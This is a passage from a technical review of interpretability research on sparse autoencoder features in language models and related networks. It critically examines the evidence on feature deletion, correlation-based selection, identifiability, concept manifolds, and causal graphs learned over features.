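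In December 2025, Mueller and colleagues tested several known concepts together, including sentiment and tense. Each feature corresponded to at most one concept, yet changing a feature generally affected several concepts. Both can be true because an autoencoder uses one set of weights to determine when a feature is active and another to determine the direction it adds to the activation. A feature can therefore respond to tense alone, even though later layers use its direction for more than tense. Joshi and colleagues cite this kind of entanglement as a limit on single-feature interventions. As a possible remedy, they mention work by Miller and colleagues, who reduced it by training features to have more nearly perpendicular directions.

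### The effect of deleting a feature

Labels are easiest to check for features that respond to a single word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted such features in six language models and measured the change in the model's score for that word (its logit). In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, the score fell significantly more than when they deleted other features of similar strength.

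Cho and colleagues had selected features whose directions were similar to the model's vector for the word. This selection alone might have produced the result, so they repeated the test against other features whose directions were equally similar to that vector. The difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

However, most of the effects were small. The average fall was 0.52 for numbers, 0.22 for function words and 0.06 for ordinary nouns. If nothing else changed, a fall of 0.52 would reduce the odds of the word by about 41%, and a fall of 0.06 by about 6%. For most nouns, the evidence supports only a modest contribution from the features, although Cho and colleagues call them causally necessary.

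Other features can also compensate for a deletion. Cho and colleagues read a prediction directly from the layer where they had deleted the feature and checked whether the word's rank stayed within twice its earlier value. The rank stayed within that limit for 96% to 98% of features from LlamaScope, a published collection of autoencoders, but for only 62% to 71% of features from another collection, GemmaScope, on the two Gemma 2 models. They attribute the gap to how the autoencoders were trained. But LlamaScope was applied to models based on Llama, and GemmaScope to Gemma models, so the language models themselves may be responsible. When Cho and colleagues compared different autoencoders on the same model, they found modest differences in causal effect.

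### Features chosen by correlation

Researchers often look for features whose activity correlates with a behaviour, then change those features to control it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why this can fail. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first coordinate has a slope of 1, which suggests that raising that coordinate by 1 would raise the output by 1, but raising it alone has no effect.

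No amount of ordinary data would expose the mistake, because the coordinates never vary separately. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves activations in a direction where the observed activations do not vary, no score based only on observed activations and outputs can determine the intervention's effect, unless we restrict how the output may respond. With a neural network, though, researchers can calculate the effect of a small change from the gradient, as Marks and colleagues did for their circuits.

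Guo and colleagues compared regression and gradient estimates of features' effects on four pairs of language models and autoencoders, using tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For features chosen by a statistical importance test, the median gradient estimate was 3% to 5% of the effect the regression predicted. For features with the largest regression coefficients, the measured effect of a small change was typically less than 1% of the regression's prediction. The gradient predicted the effects of these small changes almost exactly.

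For one prompt, "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Deleting the feature that the importance test ranked first barely changed this probability, while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

Across all deletions that had an effect, the gradient predicted the effect's direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. The comparison disadvantages the regression, which used only the last token and so predicted no effect for features that were inactive there. Guo and colleagues counted each such prediction as an error. Regressions that used every token avoided most of this problem but still overestimated the effects.

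The gradient became unreliable for most features when the change was five times the feature's highest observed activation. A large effect also does not confirm a label, since a feature may change the answer for reasons its label does not describe.

### Adding information about what changes

Identifiability theory suggests making features more reliable by using more informative data or stronger assumptions about the concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in some unknown concepts. If the pairs differ in sufficiently varied ways, the method recovers the concepts that change, but not their order or scale. Like other methods that rely on sparse changes, it cannot separate concepts that always change together, as sentiment and topic might in a poorly chosen set of pairs.

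Goyal and colleagues use differences in the model's behaviour instead. In their example, a language model judges from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It answers yes for lawyers and no for painters regardless of gender, but it answers yes more often for male accountants than for female ones. This gives four groups: high earners, men with medium earnings, women with medium earnings, and low earners. Changing only the gender moves someone between the two middle groups, and changing only the occupation moves someone from the highest group to the lowest.

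The method assumes that every relevant concept is the only difference needed between some pair of groups, and that the concepts influence the behaviour through a log-linear formula. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the method recovers the concepts up to order and scale. On artificial data with two concepts and linear mixing, the average correlation between learned and true concepts was 0.99, compared with 0.76 for a plain autoencoder. With three concepts and the most complicated mixing, the figures were 0.89 and 0.78. They also applied the method to a language model's refusals, where they acknowledge that nobody can verify the assumptions.

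In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) look for units in how activations change between layers. They argue that sparse autoencoders will unavoidably disagree, because they are trained on a single layer without accounting for what later layers do with it. Their method approximates the step from one layer to the next by a matrix acting on chosen functions of the activations. If those functions are rich enough to describe the step exactly, the matrix's eigenvalues do not depend on the choice of coordinates, and the error in estimating them falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples.

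These eigenvalues are identifiable, but they do not provide a list of understandable concepts. On sentences like the one in which Ben gives Anna a drink, their associated components predicted the effects of deletions less well than ordinary principal components did. Dhor and Chen conclude that the identifiable objects differ from the ones people can understand.

### Concepts with several dimensions

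The circle of weekdays suggests another reason why dictionaries disagree. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar curved structures for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. When they gradually moved an activation from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's predictions changed smoothly from one day to the other.

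Bhalla and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of a few points, each on its own low-dimensional surface. An autoencoder can represent such a surface with a small group of features that together cover all of it, like the horizontal and vertical axes of a circle. It can also use many features that each cover a small region, such as one part of the week. They found a mixture of the two, with some regions split very finely and others covered by several overlapping features.

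This would explain why different training runs learn different features, since they may use different axes or divide the surface into different regions. It would also explain why changing a single feature often works poorly, since the change can move the activation off the surface.

The proposed remedy is to recover groups of features instead of single ones. This fits the theorem by Zaghw and colleagues that whole blocks keep their meaning when coordinates change. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse code represents a surface with one compact group of features if three conditions hold: the reconstruction is accurate, k features exactly span the k dimensions that the surface occupies, and any two features in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). A circle occupies two dimensions, so its limit is 1/3.

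When an autoencoder does not meet these conditions, researchers can still look for features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. On artificial data, this method recovered the original surfaces without labels. In real models, many features respond to parts of several concepts, so Bhalla and colleagues consider the method unreliable but the best available.

### The theory of atomic features

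Peng and colleagues defend the simpler idea of a fixed list of one-dimensional features. They assume that a network builds every activation from M directions, using at most K at a time with nonnegative weights. The directions must differ enough that the weights can be recovered from the activation, and every set of K directions must occur with sufficiently varied weights.

Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer features per input. Any dictionary with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once. They illustrate this with a person who usually sees a tree beside a pavement and invents one word for both. That word is enough when the two appear together, but to describe a tree alone, the person has to add a second word that means "without the pavement".

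A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold every feature. With the right sparsity and a nearly optimal error, such a dictionary recovers the most common features. A feature is certain to appear if its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features too rare to fit. This guarantee is fairly weak. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, making the dictionary four times as large only doubles the number of features guaranteed. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

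The theory predicts that dictionaries of different sizes will share many features, and Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with a median of 1% for principal components. These results are good evidence that the features are not arbitrary. But many features had no match, and embedding models may differ from the inner layers of a language model.

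The results on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data are more mixed. The autoencoders found mainly the most common directions, as the theory predicts, but three of the four types missed more than 90% of the full list of directions. The theorem applies only if training finds a nearly optimal dictionary, which it may not do.

The theory is also about describing activations, not about interventions. This matters for features like "pet" and "dog", where one is always active when the other is. Let P and D be their activations, and p and d their directions. For any positive number λ,

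P·p + D·d = (P + λD)·p + D·(d − λp)

Both versions give the same activation, and each feature is active on the same inputs in both, so Peng and colleagues treat the versions as equivalent. But deleting the dog feature removes D·d in one version and D·(d − λp) in the other, which can affect the network differently. The theorem for such hierarchies guarantees only which inputs activate each feature, and that is not enough to determine the feature's causal effect.

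### Stating what a claim assumes

Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to specify the quantity they are trying to measure, the interventions they have in mind, and the alternative explanations their evidence cannot rule out. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. For example, researchers may show that changing a component alters a behaviour and then call that component "the circuit" for the behaviour, even though changing another component might have had the same effect.

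Lin and Liu propose a stricter rule. A paper should say whether its claim is causal, explain why the evidence identifies the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if they failed. For sparse autoencoders, they list four common assumptions:

- The dictionary recovers the network's own features.
- The features cannot be broken down further.
- Each feature stands for one concept.
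- The dictionary contains every feature that matters for the behaviour.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers in detail and found that none had a section setting out such assumptions. They report the same for another 30 papers, but the people coding those papers saw only the abstracts and basic publication details, which could hardly show whether a section was missing. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The ten papers are therefore the better evidence, although Lin and Liu chose them deliberately and do not claim that they are typical.

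Nanda, Engels and colleagues take the pragmatic view that methods should be judged by their results on tasks chosen as proxies for a real goal, so a feature can be useful without being unique. Marks and colleagues' work on removing gender bias supports this view, since it would not have mattered if another autoencoder had split the information about gender into different features.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a substitute task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would fail on the real task. They cite classifiers that were built on autoencoder features and stopped working when the data changed. The objection is strongest for claims about what a model lacks. The absence of a deception feature from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the dictionary may be incomplete or may have spread the concept over many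 features.

How uniquely features must be determined therefore depends on their use, and Joshi and colleagues suggest minimum standards for three cases. A simple classifier can work with linearly mixed features because it can learn to undo the mixing. Steering a model towards a concept requires the right group of features, but their individual axes may not matter. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires separate features for separate facts, the strongest standard of the three.

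## Learning a causal graph over features from activations alone

A sparse autoencoder turns the activations for each input into a row with one number for each feature. The rows for many inputs form a table like the ones biologists use for genes, so researchers can run a structure learning algorithm on it without intervening on the network. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) tried this with GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 24 layers and 355 million parameters.

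### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab and colleagues used 300 examples from each of three sets of reasoning questions: ARC-Challenge (school science), StrategyQA (questions that depend on unstated facts) and LogiQA (logic). For each dataset, they took four steps:

- Average the layer-12 activations over all the tokens of a prompt, which gives one vector per prompt.
- Train a sparse autoencoder with 256 features, exactly 13 of which are active for any prompt.
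- Keep the 64 features that are active most often.
- Fit a linear model that predicts each feature from the others, with the NOTEARS penalties on edges and cycles. (They attribute the cycle penalty to DAGMA.)

They then calculated a "Causal Fidelity Score", which compares the effects of selected features with those of random ones. The table shows the score when they selected features by number of outgoing edges, by variance, by activation strength or at random.

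| Dataset | Edges in the graph | Outgoing edges | Variance | Activation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 226 | 5.73 | 3.49 | 2.55 | 1.03 |
| StrategyQA | 260 | 5.46 | 3.21 | 2.40 | 1.03 |
| LogiQA | 234 | 5.77 | 3.45 | 2.49 | 1.03 |
| Average | | 5.65 | 3.38 | 2.48 | 1.03 |

Meherab and colleagues conclude that the graph identifies features with large causal reach. They also describe the LogiQA graph as chain-like and consider this consistent with step-by-step deduction. But the LogiQA prompts whose lengths they report contain almost no words, because the dataset stores the passage in a separate field. If the activations came from those prompts, the shape of the graph can't reflect deduction from the passage.

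Each edge is also estimated from little data. With 13 active features per prompt, the average feature is active in only about 15 of the 300 prompts. The same prompts were used for both training and evaluation.

### What the fidelity score measures

To measure a feature's effect, Meherab and colleagues set it to zero in the fitted linear model and calculate how much the model's predictions for the feature's children change. They never change the feature in GPT-2 itself.

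In a linear model, removing feature i changes the prediction for its child j by the activation of i times the coefficient of the edge. Averaged over the children, the effect is

Δᵢ = (total activation of i) × (average coefficient of i's outgoing edges)

The activations and the coefficients are enough to calculate this without an intervention. If an arrow is wrong, the formula still includes it as a causal effect.

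The score compares the 20 features with the most outgoing edges to 20 random features. It divides the effect of each selected feature by that of a random one and averages the ratios. To avoid dividing by zero, it replaces any random effect below 0.001 with 0.001, and it caps each ratio at 10.

Suppose the fitted graph has three features, each with a total activation of 1, and two edges, A → B and A → C, each with a coefficient of 0.5. The effect of A is 0.5, while B and C have no outgoing edges and therefore no effect. A has the most outgoing edges, so we compare it with a random feature:

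- If the random feature is A, the ratio is 1.
- If it is B or C, the ratio is 0.5/0.001 = 500, which the cap reduces to 10.

The expected score is (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7, whether or not A affects anything in the network. The chain B → A → C is Markov equivalent to this graph, but with the same coefficients its score is 4, because only one of the three features has no outgoing edges.

Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap because random features often have no outgoing edges. For this reason, they call the reported score a lower bound and suggest drawing the random features only from those with outgoing edges. This change would probably lower the score. If half the random features had no outgoing edges and the ratio averaged 1.3 for the other half, the score would be 5.65, which is the reported average.

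The random baseline is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Meherab and colleagues say it is near 1 by construction, and they report 1.032 for all three datasets. In the three-feature example, selecting at random gives a score of 7 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2.3. More generally, if a share q of the features has no outgoing edges, pairs in which only the selected feature has edges contribute about 10 × q × (1 − q) to the average, which is already 1.9 when q is a quarter.

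Removing the cycle penalty lowered the score to 4.2. Meherab and colleagues interpret this drop as evidence that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. But without the penalty, two features can have edges to each other, so fewer features are likely to lack outgoing edges, and that alone could lower the score.

### Edges between features of the same layer

All 64 features come from the same layer, which is a more basic problem that a better score would not solve. GPT-2 computes its layer-12 activations from those of layer 11, and the autoencoder then computes every feature from the layer-12 activations. None of the features is an input to another, so none can cause another within one forward pass (a single run of the network on a text).

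Features at one token can likewise affect only later layers at other tokens in a prompt. Attention lets a layer-12 feature at one token affect layer 13 at a later token, but not layer 12. When a model generates text, however, a feature can also affect earlier layers at later tokens, because it can influence the next token, which the model then processes from the first layer up. Meherab and colleagues only recorded activations on prompts, so this exception doesn't apply to their data.

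An edge between two features of the same layer can still reflect a real dependence. The features may share a cause in an earlier layer. For example, a feature for France in layer 5 might activate features for Paris and for the French language in layer 12. The concepts may also occur together in the text. The autoencoder can create dependence too, since only 13 features can be active at once and one that becomes active must displace another.

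In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) learn features and two kinds of linear relation between them together, one within a token and one from earlier tokens to later ones. Within a token in Pythia-160M, they found arrows from a feature for months to one for full dates, and from a feature for HTML tags to one for the content of HTML elements. They describe several of these pairs as overlapping or occurring together.

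Across tokens, the method drew an arrow from "appeals" to "affirmed" in legal documents. Court decisions often contain both words in that order. The network was processing text that somebody else had written, so its activations at "appeals" could not have caused "affirmed" to appear later. The arrow may accurately describe legal writing without describing how one feature of the network affects another.

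Song and colleagues prove that their method can identify the features and relations, but the proof assumes that each feature has its own independent noise. In a network, the variation that the method treats as noise has to come from the text. They judged the relations in Pythia by reading examples and did not test them by intervention.

### Testing an edge in the network

A real test of whether concept A affects concept B would change A's feature in the network, run the remaining layers, and measure a feature for B in a later layer. Holding the features in between at their original values would show whether the effect is direct.

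In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ran the first part of this test on all 4,065 active features in layer 5 of Geneformer, a transformer that processes the gene activity of single cells much as a language model processes words. Kendiukhov deleted each feature in 20 cells and measured the changes in the features of layers 6, 11 and 17. To count as an edge, the average change had to exceed half a standard deviation and have a consistent direction.

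This took 17.7 hours and produced 1,393,850 edges, about 2.5% of the 56 million possible ones. Half of the edges found led to layer 6 and only 18% to layer 17. The median feature had 284 outgoing edges, while 72 features had more than 1,000. Eight of the 20 features with the most edges had no known biological meaning, and an earlier study had traced only features that did. With so few cells, some of the weaker edges may be due to chance. The edges also include indirect effects, because Kendiukhov did not hold the layers in between fixed.

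Testing features one at a time doesn't show how they combine. When Kendiukhov deleted three features together, the effect was only about 59% of the sum of their separate effects, and almost no target changed by more than the sum. He concludes that the network has no logical gates that need several of these features at once. But such a gate would also produce a combined effect smaller than the sum, because if a target needs all three features, deleting any one switches it off and deleting the other two changes nothing more.

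The autoencoder can also distort the test. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied TopK autoencoders, which score every feature, keep a fixed number of the highest, and set the rest to zero. Suppose the cutoff is about 1, and features X and Y score 1.01 and 0.99. If an intervention lowers X's score by 0.03, X's activation falls to zero and Y's jumps from zero to 0.99, although the underlying scores have hardly changed.

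In five pairs of published autoencoders for small Pythia models, deleting one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change. Standard attribution graphs leave out these switches because they treat the set of active features as fixed. For one pair, the standard graph's median error was 0.739, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Reselecting the active features from the predicted scores reduced the error to 0.121.

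The new method predicted the features more accurately than the standard graph but the network's behaviour less accurately. When Li inserted the predicted features into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the correct verb form, the average error was 0.285 with the new method, 0.146 with the standard graph and 0.237 when predicting no change. The switches overstated the change in the activations, and in the real network the autoencoder's error term cancels the excess. A test of an edge should therefore also check the feature's score before the cutoff, or the effect on the network's output.

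### Observational data as a way to choose what to test

Exact tests can be very fast. Li recomputed the next layer for all 48 interventions at a token in 2.93 milliseconds on one graphics processor, which was faster than the improved prediction. If exact tests are this fast, observational structure learning may be mainly useful for suggesting which ones to run.

This only works if features that are active together are more likely than others to be causally related. In a companion study of Geneformer, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov checked whether the targets of causal edges also appeared in a graph of features that tend to be active together. Over 90% did, which he regards as validation of both methods, but that graph contained almost every feature in the layer.

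| Layers | Share of causal targets in the co-activity graph | Share of all features in the co-activity graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 5 | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| 5 → 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 → 17 | 91.7% | 91.3% |

A random set of features would have overlapped about as much. The two graphs also started from different source features, so Kendiukhov could not compare individual edges.

The best evidence for screening comes from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Its method, CircuitLasso, predicts each component of a network from components in earlier layers, using a linear regression that favours few nonzero coefficients. The order of the layers gives the causal order, which is usually unknown when learning a causal graph.

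Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose true circuits are known. CircuitLasso made an average of 3.16 errors per circuit, compared with 2.98 for a leading method that estimates the effects of interventions from gradients. It took 16 seconds per circuit, compared with 49 for the gradient method. About 81% of its errors were missed edges, which is a drawback when screening for candidate edges because later interventions can remove false candidates but can't restore missed ones.

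CircuitLasso also found false connections between features of GPT-2 small. It drew an arrow from a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to one for words ending in "-self" in layer 12, using a collection of example sentences from linguistics publications. Yin and colleagues suspect that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. The order of the layers rules out an arrow in the wrong direction, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. The researchers warn against interpreting the coefficients as exact causal effects.

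They also used a regression to choose which features to delete from the biased classifier of professors and nurses. With retraining, the Pythia classifier was 94.2% accurate, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT, and the calculations took about a sixth of the time. This result is useful, but it does not test the learned graph because the experiment used features from a single layer.

Gradients are a strong alternative for screening features. Guo and colleagues compared selection methods and found that deleting the features with the largest gradient estimates had a greater average effect on new prompts than deleting those chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression.

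Screening individual edges may not save much work, because deleting one feature tests all its outgoing edges at once. Kendiukhov covered 56 million possible edges with 4,065 deletions per cell. Screening is more useful for combinations of features. Those 4,065 features form about 8 million pairs and 11 billion triples, and Kendiukhov tested only eight triples. Observational data could suggest which features are active together often enough to be worth testing jointly.

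### Networks built around a concept graph

Another approach is to build the graph into the network, so that the graph's edges determine what the network computes. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) did this for image classifiers and a small artificial task. Its method is unrelated to that of Meherab and colleagues, despite the similar name.

The method starts with labelled concepts, such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick" for photographs of faces. An encoder turns each image into two vectors per concept, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent. The network then learns to predict each concept from the others while it learns a table of edge weights. It drops weak edges, and a penalty discourages cycles.

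When the trained network classifies an image, it first predicts the concepts that have no parents, then their children, and so on. A user can perform a hard intervention on any concept, and the network then recalculates everything downstream.

The network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one. On photographs of celebrities, it predicted 78.2% of the labels correctly, compared with 79.6% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the figures were 93.3% and 94.9%.

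The graph also made corrections more useful. Dominici and colleagues disturbed the inputs so that the network made more mistakes, then corrected some concepts by hand. On the celebrity photographs, seven corrections raised the accuracy of the remaining labels by about 15 percentage points. Models that treat the concepts as independent needed all of them corrected for a similar gain.

In another test, Dominici and colleagues fixed all the children of a concept and checked whether changing the concept still affected a later prediction. The remaining effect was exactly zero. The design guarantees this result, so it confirms that the program works as intended but is not a discovery about the network.

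The graph that determines a network's predictions may still misrepresent what causes what in the world. In one set of artificial images, hearts on the right side were large and all other objects were small, so shape and position determined size. The network instead learned an arrow from size to shape. Changing the size in this network can change the shape it predicts, even though enlarging a square would not turn it into a heart. Dominici and colleagues say they aim to make the network's reasoning transparent, not to discover the causes behind the data.

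In the same example, size alone can't determine shape, because a small object could be a square or a heart on the left. Yet the network predicted 99.4% of all labels correctly, so the vector for size must have carried other information from the image. An arrow can therefore represent more than its label suggests, and reading this one as "size determines shape" would misrepresent what the network does.

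The method also needs labels for every concept in every training example, although a vision-language model can supply them, as one did for CIFAR-10. The number of parameters grows linearly with the number of concepts, but computing time grows quadratically. Because the graph must be part of the network during training, the method can't explain an existing model such as GPT-2.
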